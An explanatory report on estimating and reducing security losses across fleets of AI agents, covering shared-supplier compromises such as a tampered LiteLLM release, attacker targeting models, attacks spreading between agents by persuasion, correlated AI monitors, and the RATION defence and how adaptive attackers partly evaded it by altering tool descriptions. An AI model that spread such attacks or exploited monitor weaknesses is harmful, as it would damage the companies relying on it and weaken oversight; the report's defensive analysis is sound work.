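If the two companies' losses are independent, 1 percent of years will be among the worst tenth for both. With a Gaussian copula, which takes its pattern of dependence from the normal distribution, and a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 3.2 percent. Two copulas with the same correlation can differ greatly in how often extreme losses coincide. A copula can also link the number of claims to their size. *Regression for Copula-linked Compound Distributions with Applications in Modeling Aggregate Insurance Claims* (2019)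 did this for property insurance and found that claims tended to be smaller when there were more of them.

A copula fitted to past losses describes how those losses were related under the defences in place at the time. Suppose two shops have usually been attacked in the same years because the same criminals tried both. The fitted copula has a positive correlation, so it predicts few losses at the second shop in years when the first has few. If the first shop then installs a strong defence and the criminals spend all their time on the second, the first shop's losses fall while the second's rise, which is the opposite of what the copula predicts.

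Copulas have a further weakness when a company reduces an agent's permissions. In the ten-agent fleet, halving the damage the operations agent could do still leaves it able to do far more than the support agents. Its rank doesn't change, so a copula linking damage to likelihood would give it the same chance of compromise as before. But if attackers chose agents in proportion to damage, its likelihood would fall, and the size of the fall would depend on whether they gave up or turned to the support agents. The company couldn't use the copula to predict which of these would happen, even if it fit the old data perfectly.

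## Shared models and suppliers as targets

Many AI agents depend on the same model, software library or supplier. An attacker who compromises one of these shared components can reach every agent that uses it, so its blast radius is often far larger than any single agent's. A list of scores for individual agents omits the shared component. A large blast radius may also attract attackers, although that depends on whether a popular component takes more effort to break into than an obscure one.

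### The missing row

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets software call many companies' models through one interface. In October 2026, an attacker released a tampered version that stole login credentials. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the tampered version stayed online for about two hours and that the security company Wiz put downloads at about 49,000. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

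The attack began in May, when the company behind LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. It removed the file but didn't revoke the key. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) reports that the key led to the theft of three access tokens for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code, and then to the tampered release. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) traces the theft to startup hooks, which run code whenever Python starts. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) had reported on earlier malicious releases of the same library.

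Suppose a company has 200 agents, each with a 2 percent chance of direct compromise a year and a blast radius of $100,000. Its risk list has 200 rows, each showing an expected loss of $2,000 a year. All the agents use one library, and there is a 1 percent chance each year that a tampered release gives an attacker control of them all. The library's blast radius is $20 million and its expected loss is $200,000 a year, a hundred times that of any agent on the list.

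The assessor could add the library's 1 percent to every agent's likelihood. Each row would then rise to $3,000, and the total of $600,000 would be about right. But the list still wouldn't show that securing one library could save $200,000 a year, or that the company could lose $20 million in a day.

The library's effective blast radius may be smaller, because a tampered release harms only the agents that install it. If one agent in ten installed it before the release disappeared, the damage would be $2 million. A company that waited a few days before installing new versions would have avoided the October release, although it would also get security fixes later.

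Customers can do much less about the likelihood of compromise. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (2022) points out that they cannot control a project's security practices and can see little of them. Nagaraj and Lee recommend that a company's register of agents also list the models, prompt templates, tool definitions and document collections the agents share. A new version of a shared model would then be a reason to retest the whole fleet.

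### 256 agents on one model

Nagaraj and Lee simulated what sharing a model does to a fleet's losses. Their paper is preliminary, its views are their own rather than the Federal Reserve's, and its numbers are illustrative. They calculated how much capital a company would need per agent to cover recoverable financial losses at the 99 percent level:

| Fleet | Capital per agent |
|---|---|
| One agent | $2,245 |
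| 256 independent agents | $153 |
| 256 agents sharing a model | $782 |

The expected loss is only $59 per agent. In the independent fleet, good and bad outcomes largely cancel out, so the company needs little more capital than that per agent. The fleet sharing a model needs about five times as much, roughly $200,000 in total instead of $39,000.

Nagaraj and Lee's figures show that the shared fleet does benefit from diversification. It needs 35 percent of the $2,245 per agent that a fleet of any size would need if its agents' losses moved together perfectly. Nagaraj and Lee nevertheless call the shared fleet's failures nearly "comonotone", meaning that they rise and fall together, and say that the fleet gets essentially no benefit from diversification.

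The simulation's settings help explain the difference. A common factor makes attacks more likely on all the agents at once, but chance also affects each agent independently. With an overall attack rate of 3 percent and a correlation of 0.55, about 41 percent of the agents would be under attack at the 99th percentile. A tampered update that every agent installs could affect all of them, while an exploit that works only with certain tools might affect far fewer. A company that applied the $782 figure to its own fleet would also be assuming a correlation of 0.55.

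### When the shared component becomes the best target

The simulation fixes how often attacks occur. Nagaraj and Lee also model an attacker who chooses between the shared component and one separate target. The attacker's profits are:

Shared component: λMK − c_c − Π_c

Separate target: λv − c_i

K is the number of agents that rely on the component, and M is the harm an attack through it does to each agent. v is the harm at the separate target, and λ is the value the attacker places on each unit of harm. The two attacks cost c_c and c_i. Π_c is the expected penalty for attacking something important enough to provoke an investigation or retaliation. The model omits any such penalty for the separate target.

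The shared component is the better target when its profit is higher. Setting the two profits equal and solving for K gives the threshold:

K* = (c_c + Π_c − c_i + λv) / (λM)

If λ = 1, M = 10, v = 30, c_i = 20 and c_c + Π_c = 500, with amounts in thousands of dollars, then K* = (500 − 20 + 30) / 10 = 51. With 51 agents, either attack earns $10,000. With 52, attacking the shared component earns $20,000, so the attacker prefers it.

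The threshold K* is lower for an attacker who cares more about causing harm. It falls to 7.8 if λ is 10, and approaches v/M, which is 3, as λ grows further. If the supplier makes an attack $100,000 more expensive, the threshold rises by ten agents. If every customer halves the harm an attacker can do through the component, the threshold doubles to 102. A single customer can do little to bring about either change, so Nagaraj and Lee want regulators to supervise widely used model providers as critical suppliers.

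The threshold of 51 depends on assumptions that favor the shared attack. It assumes that the attacker compares the shared attack with only one separate attack. If the whole $500,000 is money the attacker would have to spend, the same sum would pay for 25 separate attacks with a total profit of $250,000, and attacking the shared component would be better only above 75 agents. The formula also assumes that every agent suffers the full harm. If only one in ten installs the tampered release, the threshold rises to 510.

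Most importantly, the formula lets the attacker's gain grow with every additional agent, although Nagaraj and Lee say elsewhere in the paper that a profit-seeking attacker can extract only a limited amount. If a shortage of money mules kept a thief from collecting more than $400,000, the shared component would not be the better target, however many agents used it. Stolen cloud credentials may be easier to exploit in bulk, since an attacker can test them automatically, as the LiteLLM case shows.

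### How adding agents can attract attacks

In Nagaraj and Lee's next model, the attacker decides how much effort to put into the shared component. More effort raises the probability p of a successful attack on the whole fleet, but each further increase costs more than the last. The attacker maximises:

λMKp − κp²/2

Here κ sets how quickly the cost rises. The best choice is p = λMK/κ, capped at 1. Below that cap, the attack probability is proportional to the number of agents, so shared components have a targeting exponent of 1.

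Nagaraj and Lee use λM = 1 and κ = 2,000. The table gives losses in units of the harm that one attack does to one agent. Its last column gives the expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases. The expected shortfall includes an average loss of 0.15 per agent from ordinary causes.

| Agents | Attack probability | Fleet's expected loss from attacks | Expected shortfall per agent |
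|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.25% | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 2.5% | 1.25 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 5% | 5 | 1.15 |
| 200 | 10% | 20 | 1.15 |

Doubling the fleet quadruples the expected loss from attacks, because twice as many agents suffer an attack that is twice as likely. The expected shortfall per agent stops rising at 100 agents, where all of the worst 5 percent of cases already include an attack. If attackers ignored fleet size and p stayed at 3 percent, the expected shortfall would be 0.75 per agent in any large fleet.

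The attack probability p rises with fleet size only if the attacker's gain grows faster than the cost κ. If κ rose in proportion to the number of users, perhaps because popular suppliers could afford better security, p would stay the same. If κ rose faster than that, larger fleets would suffer fewer attacks. The evidence on cost is mixed. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* notes that even heavily used open-source projects receive little funding, and an old key was enough to break into LiteLLM when it was widely used. A large model provider, however, can spend far more on defence. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (2013) argued that widely copied software is "a particularly attractive target", but did not measure what attackers prefer.

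K also includes everyone who uses the component. A company that adds ten agents to a model with a million users barely changes anyone's reason to attack that model. But if the company doubles the number of agents that rely on its own login system, it may double what an attacker could gain by breaking into it.

### Using more than one model or supplier

Under this model, a company could reduce its expected loss by dividing its agents between separate components. Suppose 100 agents rely on one internal system, with an expected loss of 5. If the company moves half of them to a second system, each system has 50 agents and an expected loss of 1.25, for a total of 2.5. If the attack probability did not depend on the number of agents, the total would stay at 5, but the company would be less likely to lose all 100 agents at once.

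Both calculations assume that an attack on one system doesn't help with the other. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) found that treating the flaws in different versions of software as independent overestimates the effort an attacker needs. Independence may become less common. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), programs from different companies could contain the same mistakes if a few AI systems write much of the world's software.

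Even when flaws are unrelated, attackers may not need many exploits. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which three or four sets of software run on 90 percent of machines, so one exploit for each would put all those machines at risk. A company that split its agents between two popular models would likewise be protected only until attackers had a working method for both.

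Monitors can have a shared weakness too. If a company uses several AI monitors and averages their readings, the random error in the average has a variance, relative to one monitor's, of:

(1 − r)/N + r

If the correlation between monitors' errors is 0.3, ten monitors are only as useful as 2.7 independent ones, and no number of them is as useful as more than about 3.3. Adding copies of the same monitor therefore helps less and less, while a monitor built on a different model could help much more if it makes different mistakes.

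### What the worst cases contain

Nagaraj and Lee also consider attackers who want to cause as much damage as possible. In their model, a destructive attacker who succeeds causes a catastrophic loss through the shared component. Otherwise, the loss comes from a profit-seeking attacker and is always smaller. Expected shortfall at level τ is the average loss in the worst 1 − τ of cases. If the destructive attacker succeeds with a probability above 1 − τ, the expected shortfall equals the catastrophic loss, whatever the profit-seekers do.

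In their example, 5 percent of attackers are destructive and 80 percent of those succeed, so the probability of a catastrophe is 4 percent. A catastrophe causes a loss of 10 units. The worst 2.5 percent of cases are all catastrophes, so the expected shortfall at that level is 10. In the worst 5 percent, four-fifths of cases are catastrophes and the rest are ordinary losses, which lower the expected shortfall to 8.27.

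The result follows almost directly from the 4 percent, which Nagaraj and Lee chose. Suppose a catastrophe costs $10 million and ordinary losses never exceed $1 million:

| Probability of a catastrophe | Expected shortfall, worst 2.5% |
|---|---|
| 4% | $10 million |
| 2% | at most $8.2 million |
| 0.1% | at most $1.36 million |

Nagaraj and Lee go too far in concluding that attackers' costs affect ordinary losses but not the worst ones. The 4 percent includes the 80 percent success rate, and a supplier that halved that rate would move from the first row to the second. They are right on the narrower point that a defence which makes profit-seekers go elsewhere may not deter someone who wants destruction.

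They also argue that past incidents provide little information about such attacks, because most known incidents come from criminals who preferred easier targets. More of the same data therefore wouldn't, in their view, show how often a destructive attacker will strike. They propose that regulators test institutions against an assumed catastrophe instead of extrapolating from past losses. Trout and colleagues similarly suggest that the US government, which each year asks insurers to model a particular terrorist attack, could choose one that involves AI.

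Companies have used AI agents widely for only a few years, so the lack of a catastrophe so far can't rule out Nagaraj and Lee's figure. If the chance of a catastrophe were 4 percent a year, there would still be an 82 percent chance of going five years without one. A longer record would be stronger evidence, since the chance of going 75 years without one would be only about 5 percent.

An assessor can still use past thefts to estimate how often attackers get into shared components. The thieves behind the Drift and LiteLLM incidents targeted shared suppliers, and LiteLLM's attacker gained control of all the project's code repositories. Someone who wanted to destroy data could have used the same access to release software that deleted it. However, the assessor would have to guess how often attackers with such access would want to cause a catastrophe.

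### Attacks that spread between agents

An attacker can also start with one agent and spread to others through shared tools or credentials. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, each compromised agent passes the attack on to an average of β others. Outbreaks stay small if β is below 1. Above 1, the connections that would carry the attack join a share S of the fleet into one large cluster:

S = 1 − exp(−βS)

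When β is 1.5, S is 58 percent, so an attacker who enters through an agent in the cluster reaches 58 percent of the fleet. An attacker who enters at random has a 58 percent chance of hitting the cluster and otherwise reaches only a few agents, so the average outbreak is 0.58 × 0.58, or about 34 percent of the fleet.

The attacker can be sure of the full 58 percent only by knowing in advance which connections will carry the attack. More realistically, the attacker can find a well-connected agent. If agents have five connections on average and each carries the attack 30 percent of the time, β is 1.5. Starting from an agent with ten connections then gives an 85 percent chance of reaching the cluster and an average outbreak of about 50 percent. An attacker who can easily try again may not need to choose where to start, since three random entries have a 93 percent chance of reaching the cluster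 at least once.

If the company divides its fleet into ten isolated segments, an attacker can reach at most about 6 percent of the fleet for each segment they enter. An attacker who enters three segments can reach about 17 percent, and one who enters all ten can again reach 58 percent.

If one stolen password opens every segment, a single theft gives the attacker entry to all ten. Nagaraj and Lee therefore say that segments need separate credentials, identity systems and supply chains. A tampered library installed in every segment also defeats the division, and the attack doesn't have to spread between agents.

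Segments can also fail if agents in different segments read each other's messages. A compromised agent could persuade another agent to carry out a request that looks legitimate. Suppose each compromised agent spreads the attack to an average of 0.8 others through technical connections and 0.4 through persuasion. Neither route could sustain a large outbreak alone, but together they raise β to 1.2, and an outbreak could reach 31 percent of the fleet. This assumes that a persuaded agent can spread the attack by both routes. If persuasion alone reached an average of 1.5 others across the whole fleet, a large outbreak would cover at least 58 percent of it, however many technical segments the company had.

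A company could estimate β by planting a harmless instruction in one agent and counting how many others receive it directly from that agent and act on it, then repeating the test from other agents. A result of 0.6 would suggest that outbreaks stay small. But a real attacker would probably write a more persuasive instruction than the tester's. If that made each connection two-thirds more likely to carry the attack, β would rise to 1.

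## How to add up risk across a fleet of agents

To estimate a fleet's total risk, a security team can estimate the risk from each type of attacker separately, based on which agents that type would attack, and then add the risk from events that hit many agents at once. The total depends heavily on how strongly attackers prefer agents that could do more damage, which few teams will know. Teams can still compare controls, because some are worth their cost under every plausible pattern of attack.

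A team could follow these steps:

1. List the types of attacker and how many attempts each makes in a year.
2. Choose a targeting rule for each type, which divides its attempts among the agents.
3. Estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds.
4. Estimate the average damage when it does, including whatever the attacker can reach from that agent.
5. Add events that hit shared components, such as a tampered library.
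6. Report the expected loss, a range, and the expected shortfall, here the average loss in the worst 1 percent of years.
7. Repeat the calculation for each proposed control.

For direct attacks, the team adds up this product over every attacker type and every agent:

Attempts × share aimed at the agent × chance of success × damage

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, broke nine kinds of cyberattack into similar factors. They modeled ransomware attacks on small and large companies separately, so the number of attackers could vary with target size. This split avoids multiplying an average likelihood by an average damage.

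### Attempts and success rates

The earlier fleet has nine support agents that could each cause $100,000 of damage and one operations agent that could cause $5.1 million. In this example, the company expects two types of attacker. Bulk senders deliver a total of 150 hostile messages a year, spread evenly over the agents. Five determined attackers a year each pick one agent, with probability proportional to the damage it could cause, and attack it up to 15 times.

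The company's own logs are the best source for the number of attempts. Public data can help with agents that browse the web. Khodayari (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and found instructions aimed at AI systems on 11,700 pages, or about one in 100,000. Many of these instructions were attempts to improve someone's reputation or keep bots away from content. An agent that reads 100,000 pages a year might therefore encounter one injected instruction, and quite possibly not one meant to steal anything. The company should also update its count as it uses its agents more. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurance premiums follow usage for a similar reason.

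The targeting rule is easy to leave out. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) lets analysts estimate attack frequency directly and skip the layer that accounts for the value the attacker expects. An analyst who does this must make sure that the frequency estimate already reflects that value.

The company could start with the success rates from Anthropic's September 2026 tests of Claude Fable 5.1, in which attacks succeeded 0.1 percent of the time on the first attempt and 1.0 percent of the time within 15 attempts. At those rates, the bulk senders cause 150 × 0.001 = 0.15 compromises a year and the determined attackers cause 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, for a total of 0.2.

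This estimate depends heavily on the choice of model. In the same tests, attackers succeeded against most of the other companies' models 24 to 53 percent of the time within 15 attempts. At 24 percent, the five determined attackers alone would cause 1.2 compromises a year. The testers chose attacks that had worked well against several models, so ordinary spam may succeed less often, while an attack written for this company may succeed more often.

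The company should also count every route into an agent. *MATRA* recommends assessing both the easiest route and all routes together. If email, web pages and support tickets each give attackers an independent 1 percent chance a year of compromising the agent, the total risk is about 3 percent, but assessing only the easiest route would give 1 percent.

### Damage and shared events

An agent's stated purpose is a poor basis for estimating the damage it could do. Kovrr's *What to Require Before Trusting an Agent Risk Figure* (2026), a guide from a company that sells risk-measurement software, advises listing the permissions the agent actually holds and following every chain of agents it can call. It also includes the time to detection in the damage estimate. For example, if an agent can send a $500 refund every minute and the company takes four hours to notice, the loss is 240 × $500 = $120,000.

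Suppose the $100,000 and $5.1 million already include this onward access. Bulk senders hit an average agent, so the expected loss from them is 0.15 × $600,000 = $90,000 a year. The determined attackers do an average of $4.35 million of damage per compromise, so they add 0.05 × $4.35 million = $217,500 a year.

Replacing the two types of attacker with one average attacker would understate the company's expected loss. Three quarters of compromises have a targeting exponent of 0 and one quarter have an exponent of 1, so the average exponent is 0.25. Applying that average to all 0.2 expected compromises gives an expected loss of about $249,000, while treating the types separately gives $307,500.

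Finally, suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance each year that a tampered library gives an attacker control of all ten agents. That event would cost $6 million, so it adds $30,000 to the expected loss, for a total of $337,500. The company would have to raise the 0.5 percent estimate if it used a component popular enough to attract attackers by itself.

### Mean, range and expected shortfall

The $337,500 is a poor guide to the loss in any one year. If direct compromises are independent and each agent is compromised at most once a year, the company has about a 6 percent chance of losing $5 million or more. The expected shortfall is about $5.6 million.

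The company can estimate a range for the expected loss by changing the inputs it trusts least. If the determined attackers ignored damage and the chance of a tampered library were 0.1 percent, the expected loss would be $126,000. If they attacked only the operations agent and the chance of a tampered library were 1 percent, it would be $405,000. Both figures are based on 0.2 direct compromises a year, which is also uncertain. Doubling the number of attempts would double the expected loss from direct attacks.

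Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change the risk from one kind of ransomware attack. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. A probability cannot exceed 1, which limits how far estimates of it can differ, but the other inputs have no such limit. A company should therefore usually allow wider ranges for attempts and damage than for the chance of success.

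A larger fleet with many uncertain inputs needs a Monte Carlo simulation, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends for combining experts' estimates. A computer draws a value for each input from its range, calculates a loss, and repeats this thousands of times. To get an expected shortfall, the team must also simulate which attacks succeed in each year, because averaging over those outcomes would only give a range for the mean loss and leave out the worst years.

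The simulation should also draw the outcomes of related attacks together. Suppose the 150 bulk messages are 15 campaigns, each sent to all ten agents, and each campaign fools either every agent or none. The expected loss stays the same, but the chance of losing the whole fleet in a year rises from about 0.5 to 2 percent, and the expected shortfall rises to $6 million.

### Testing a control

The company can now compare controls. In this table, the bulk senders never change their behaviour. When the operations agent becomes less valuable, the determined attackers who lose interest in it either move to the support agents or stop.

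| Control | Expected loss a year | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| None | $337,500 | $5.6 million |
| Halve the operations agent's reach | $165,000 if attackers move, $124,000 if they stop | $3.1 million |
| Halve the success rate of every attempt | $184,000 | $5.6 million |
| Halve the chance of a tampered library | $322,500 | $5.4 million |

Halving the success rate reduces the expected loss almost as much as halving the operations agent's reach does, but it barely changes the worst years. Attackers would still compromise the operations agent in almost 3 percent of years, so the worst 1 percent of years would still include losses of more than $5 million.

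Xu and colleagues consider a control worthwhile when it removes more expected loss than it costs. By that rule, the company should pay up to about $154,000 a year to halve the success rate. A company that couldn't survive a $5 million loss should probably pay more for the cut in reach than the expected loss it removes, because the rule doesn't account for how losses are spread over the years.

### When nobody knows the targeting pattern

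The worked example assumed that a quarter of compromises follow damage. To see how much such assumptions matter, suppose that all 0.2 compromises follow one targeting exponent, and leave out the tampered library. The savings come from halving the operations agent's reach to $2.55 million:

| Targeting exponent | Expected loss today | Saving if attacks move | Saving if attacks stop |
|---|---|---|---|
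| 0 | $120,000 | $51,000 | $51,000 |
| 0.5 | $462,000 | $266,000 | $292,000 |
| 1 | $870,000 | $488,000 | $650,000 |

Attackers ignore damage when the exponent is 0, so none of them move or stop. When it is 1, the saving is about ten times as large, even if every lost attack moves to another agent in the fleet.

The company may not need to know the exponent. If cutting the agent's permissions costs $40,000 a year, the cut pays for itself in every row. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself whenever the exponent is above about 0.17, even if the attacks move. The earlier company-size data gave exponents of 0.19 and 0.52, but those describe companies rather than agents, so they only weakly support spending the $100,000. The company would still need to use its logs or decoys to check whether the exponent for its agents is above about 0.17.

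The effect on the worst years depends less on the exponent. Whether the exponent is 0 or 1, attackers compromise the operations agent in more than 1 percent of years, so halving its reach cuts the expected shortfall from just over $5.1 million to about $2.6 million.

If the company doesn't know how compromise likelihood relates to blast radius across its agents, the expected loss could be between the earlier bounds of $20,000 and $1.02 million. Assuming that agents with a larger blast radius are at least as likely to be compromised as the others raises the lower bound to $120,000. That assumption would be wrong if the company had defended its operations agent unusually well.

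### Choosing a method

The exponent table uses a corrected product: the company multiplies likelihood by damage for each agent after adjusting the likelihoods for targeting. The alternatives need different data and fail in different ways:

| Method | Data needed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected product | Total compromises, damage per agent, targeting exponent | The exponent comes from biased records, or changes when defences change |
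| Two-level optimisation | The attacker's gain, cost and chance of success for each agent under each defence | A small error in the attacker's profits can reverse the predicted response |
| Worst case over attacker types | A list of attacker types, with no probabilities for them | The list omits a type, or an unrealistic type decides the answer |
| Bounds | Total compromises, smallest and largest damage | The bounds are too far apart to settle the decision |

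Of the four methods, only Cox's two-level optimisation is built to predict where attackers will go after each change. It makes most sense when a company faces a few well-understood criminals and is choosing between large investments. The corrected product suits routine comparisons, because the company can easily recalculate it with several exponents.

The worst-case method helps when the company can describe its possible attackers but cannot say how common they are. Suppose it can afford either to halve the operations agent's reach or to buy a filter that halves every success rate. If attacks move and the total number of attempts stays fixed, the expected losses are:

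| Attackers' behaviour | Neither control | Halve reach | Buy filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only support agents | $20,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Ignore damage | $120,000 | $69,000 | $60,000 |
| Attack in proportion to damage | $870,000 | $382,000 | $435,000 |

The filter does better in two of the three rows, but halving the reach has the less costly worst case. Halving the reach also risks less if the company is wrong about its attackers, because it could cost at most $10,000 more than the filter, while the filter could cost $53,000 more than halving the reach.

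The answer depends on which attackers are on the list. If the company adds attackers who attack only the operations agent, both controls have a worst case of $510,000, and the method no longer favours either. A team should therefore check whether one unlikely attacker determines the result.

### Limits that need no attack probability

Some controls limit the damage from a compromise no matter who attacks or how often. Suppose $4 million of the operations agent's $5.1 million comes from irreversible transfers. If the company removes the transfer tool, a compromise can cost at most $1.1 million, and the company can work that out without estimating p.

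Nagaraj and Lee prove that detection and recovery cannot substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible. Their proof assumes that no review can stop the irreversible action in time. That assumption doesn't hold for a company that requires a person to approve each transfer before it goes out, so the company may be able to keep the tool if the approver actually checks each transfer.

The company could also keep the tool and cap the total it can transfer. With a cap of $50,000 a day and a reliable daily check of the account, an attacker could take about $50,000 before anyone noticed. A limit on each transfer wouldn't cap the total, because an attacker could make a hundred transfers of $10,000. The cap has to be enforced outside the agent, where an attacker who controls the agent can't change it. If several agents draw on the same account, the account needs its own cap too, since ten agents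 could otherwise take $500,000 in a day.

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, October 2026), a paper mainly from the AI company Perplexity, tests a system that limits accumulated activity. In one example, a hostile log entry makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent is allowed to restart the service, so a check on each action would find nothing wrong, but the repeated restarts keep the service offline.

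Before a task starts, RATION uses a language model to turn the user's request into fixed rules, such as who may receive an email, how large one transfer may be, or how many emails the agent may send in total. The system also uses records of similar tasks to set a list of permitted tools and thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact outsiders, and the amount of text processed. By default, each threshold is the level that 95 percent of past runs stayed within. An ordinary program then checks every tool call, so instructions in a hostile message can't override the check.

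RATION cut the attack success rate from 38.7 to 16.5 percent on DTap, a benchmark of attacks in 14 kinds of work. Agents under attack completed 69.1 percent of their tasks with RATION and 65.7 percent without it. A stricter defence that removed tools cut attack success to 11.2 percent, but agents completed only 27.3 percent of their tasks. On three other benchmarks, RATION cut attack success to 1.4 percent or less.

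Du and colleagues also added the controls one at a time. On the AgentDyn benchmark, rules for single actions lowered attack success from 53.7 to 22.4 percent, and adding limits on totals lowered it to 9.1 percent. Adding the tool list and the activity thresholds lowered it to 1.4 percent. In DTap's telecom tasks, however, the thresholds didn't reduce attack success once the other controls were in place. Most of the benefit came from rules based on what the user had asked for.

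The thresholds also don't put a firm limit on damage. When an agent reaches one, RATION holds the call, asks the agent to reconsider, and raises the threshold by half. An agent that an attacker has thoroughly fooled can propose the same call again. After four checks, the threshold is about five times the original. A company that wants a guaranteed maximum loss needs fixed limits on totals, which RATION sets only if the user's request contains them.

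In the telecom tasks, attackers who knew how RATION worked raised their success rate from 6.4 percent to as much as 15.7 percent. All their successes came from changing the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. Restoring the original descriptions before each run cut the rate to 1.2 percent, even after the attackers had adapted again.

If the reduction on DTap carried over to the ten-agent fleet and attackers made as many attempts as before, the expected loss would fall from $120,000 to about $51,000 with an exponent of 0, and from $870,000 to about $371,000 with an exponent of 1. DTap measures whether attackers achieve their goals, not how much money they take, so any decrease in the loss per successful attack would lower these totals further.

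### Objections to measuring risk

Some security experts think teams should spend much less time on calculations like these. In *Risk Is Not a Hammer, and Most Hazards Aren't Nails*, a talk at the USENIX Security conference, Shostack (2025) argued that risk framing "is creating more problems than it solves". Shostack doubted that estimating or communicating risk would do much to reduce likelihood or impact, even if a company could quantify them. Shostack would rather the industry agree on standards, such as how many employees may fail a phishing test, because many companies that set their own limits will set them too high or too low.

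SC Media's *OWASP Global AppSec* reports on another Shostack talk, from November 2025. Many in the audience had used risk to quantify a security problem, but far fewer said they'd had the data they needed. Shostack called such risk estimates guessing and suggested considering the cost of each fix, or ranking problems by severity alone, as Microsoft does with its "bug bars".

If AI agents that could do more damage are at least as likely to be compromised as those that could do less, ranking them by damage gives the same order as ranking them by expected loss. A company deciding which agent to examine first may then need no probabilities. But the ranking isn't enough to decide whether to spend $40,000 or $400,000 on fixing the operations agent. For that, the company also needs an estimate of how much the fix would save.

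Donn Parker argued in the Inside Risks (2007) column of *Communications of the ACM* that security risk cannot be measured, because the frequency and impact of incidents depend on each other in unknown ways, under the control of enemies whose skills and motives are also unknown. Attackers who can't exploit one weakness often try another, so reducing one risk may raise or lower others. Parker wanted companies to practise diligence instead, by meeting legal requirements and standards and doing at least as well as similar organisations. He made an exception for frequent losses such as virus attacks, where a company can calculate the return on its spending from experience.

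Parker was right that a company cannot find one reliable number without knowing how frequency and impact are related. But the fleet's expected loss from direct attacks stays within its bounds whatever the relationship, so a control that costs $2 million a year can't pay for itself by reducing those losses. The harder problem is that the bounds assume 0.2 compromises a year, and a company with no recorded compromises may not know whether the true figure is 0.02 or 2. The bounds would be a hundred times further apart at 2 than at 0.02. With that much uncertainty, a firm limit on damage would be a better investment than a more detailed model.

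Matching peers is a weak test of diligence when the whole industry is new. Most of the highly exposed agents that Adversa AI scored lacked adequate defences, so a company could match its peers and still leave a powerful agent exposed.

Murray and colleagues defend numerical estimates for a different reason. They say publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree, although they advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. In the ten-agent fleet, two managers who disagree about the cut in permissions might discover that they agree on its cost and on the damage the agent could do, and disagree only about whether attackers care about damage. They could then test whether attackers do, which they couldn't have done if one had called the risk "high" and the other "medium".

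### When a plain ranking is good enough

Ranking agents by likelihood times damage is still good enough for many everyday decisions. The shop's refund agent had an expected loss of $10,000 a year, and its ticket-sorting agent had one of $2,000. The estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of five to reverse that order. Attackers who preferred the more damaging agent would widen the gap, so the shop can start with the refund agent without modelling attackers' preferences.

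Close rankings need more care, especially when the second-ranked agent can do much more damage. Suppose one agent has a 10 percent chance of being compromised and would cause $100,000 of damage, while another has a 1 percent chance and would cause $900,000. Their expected losses are $10,000 and $9,000. If those likelihoods assume equal numbers of attempts, but attempts actually rise with the square root of damage, the second agent receives three times as many attempts as the first. Its expected loss is then 2.7 times the first agent's, so it should rank first.

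Multiplying the averages also gives an accurate enough fleet total when the agents can do similar amounts of damage. If the standard deviation of damage is less than 30 percent of the mean, the result is at most about 9 percent too low, even when attackers choose agents in proportion to the damage each could do.
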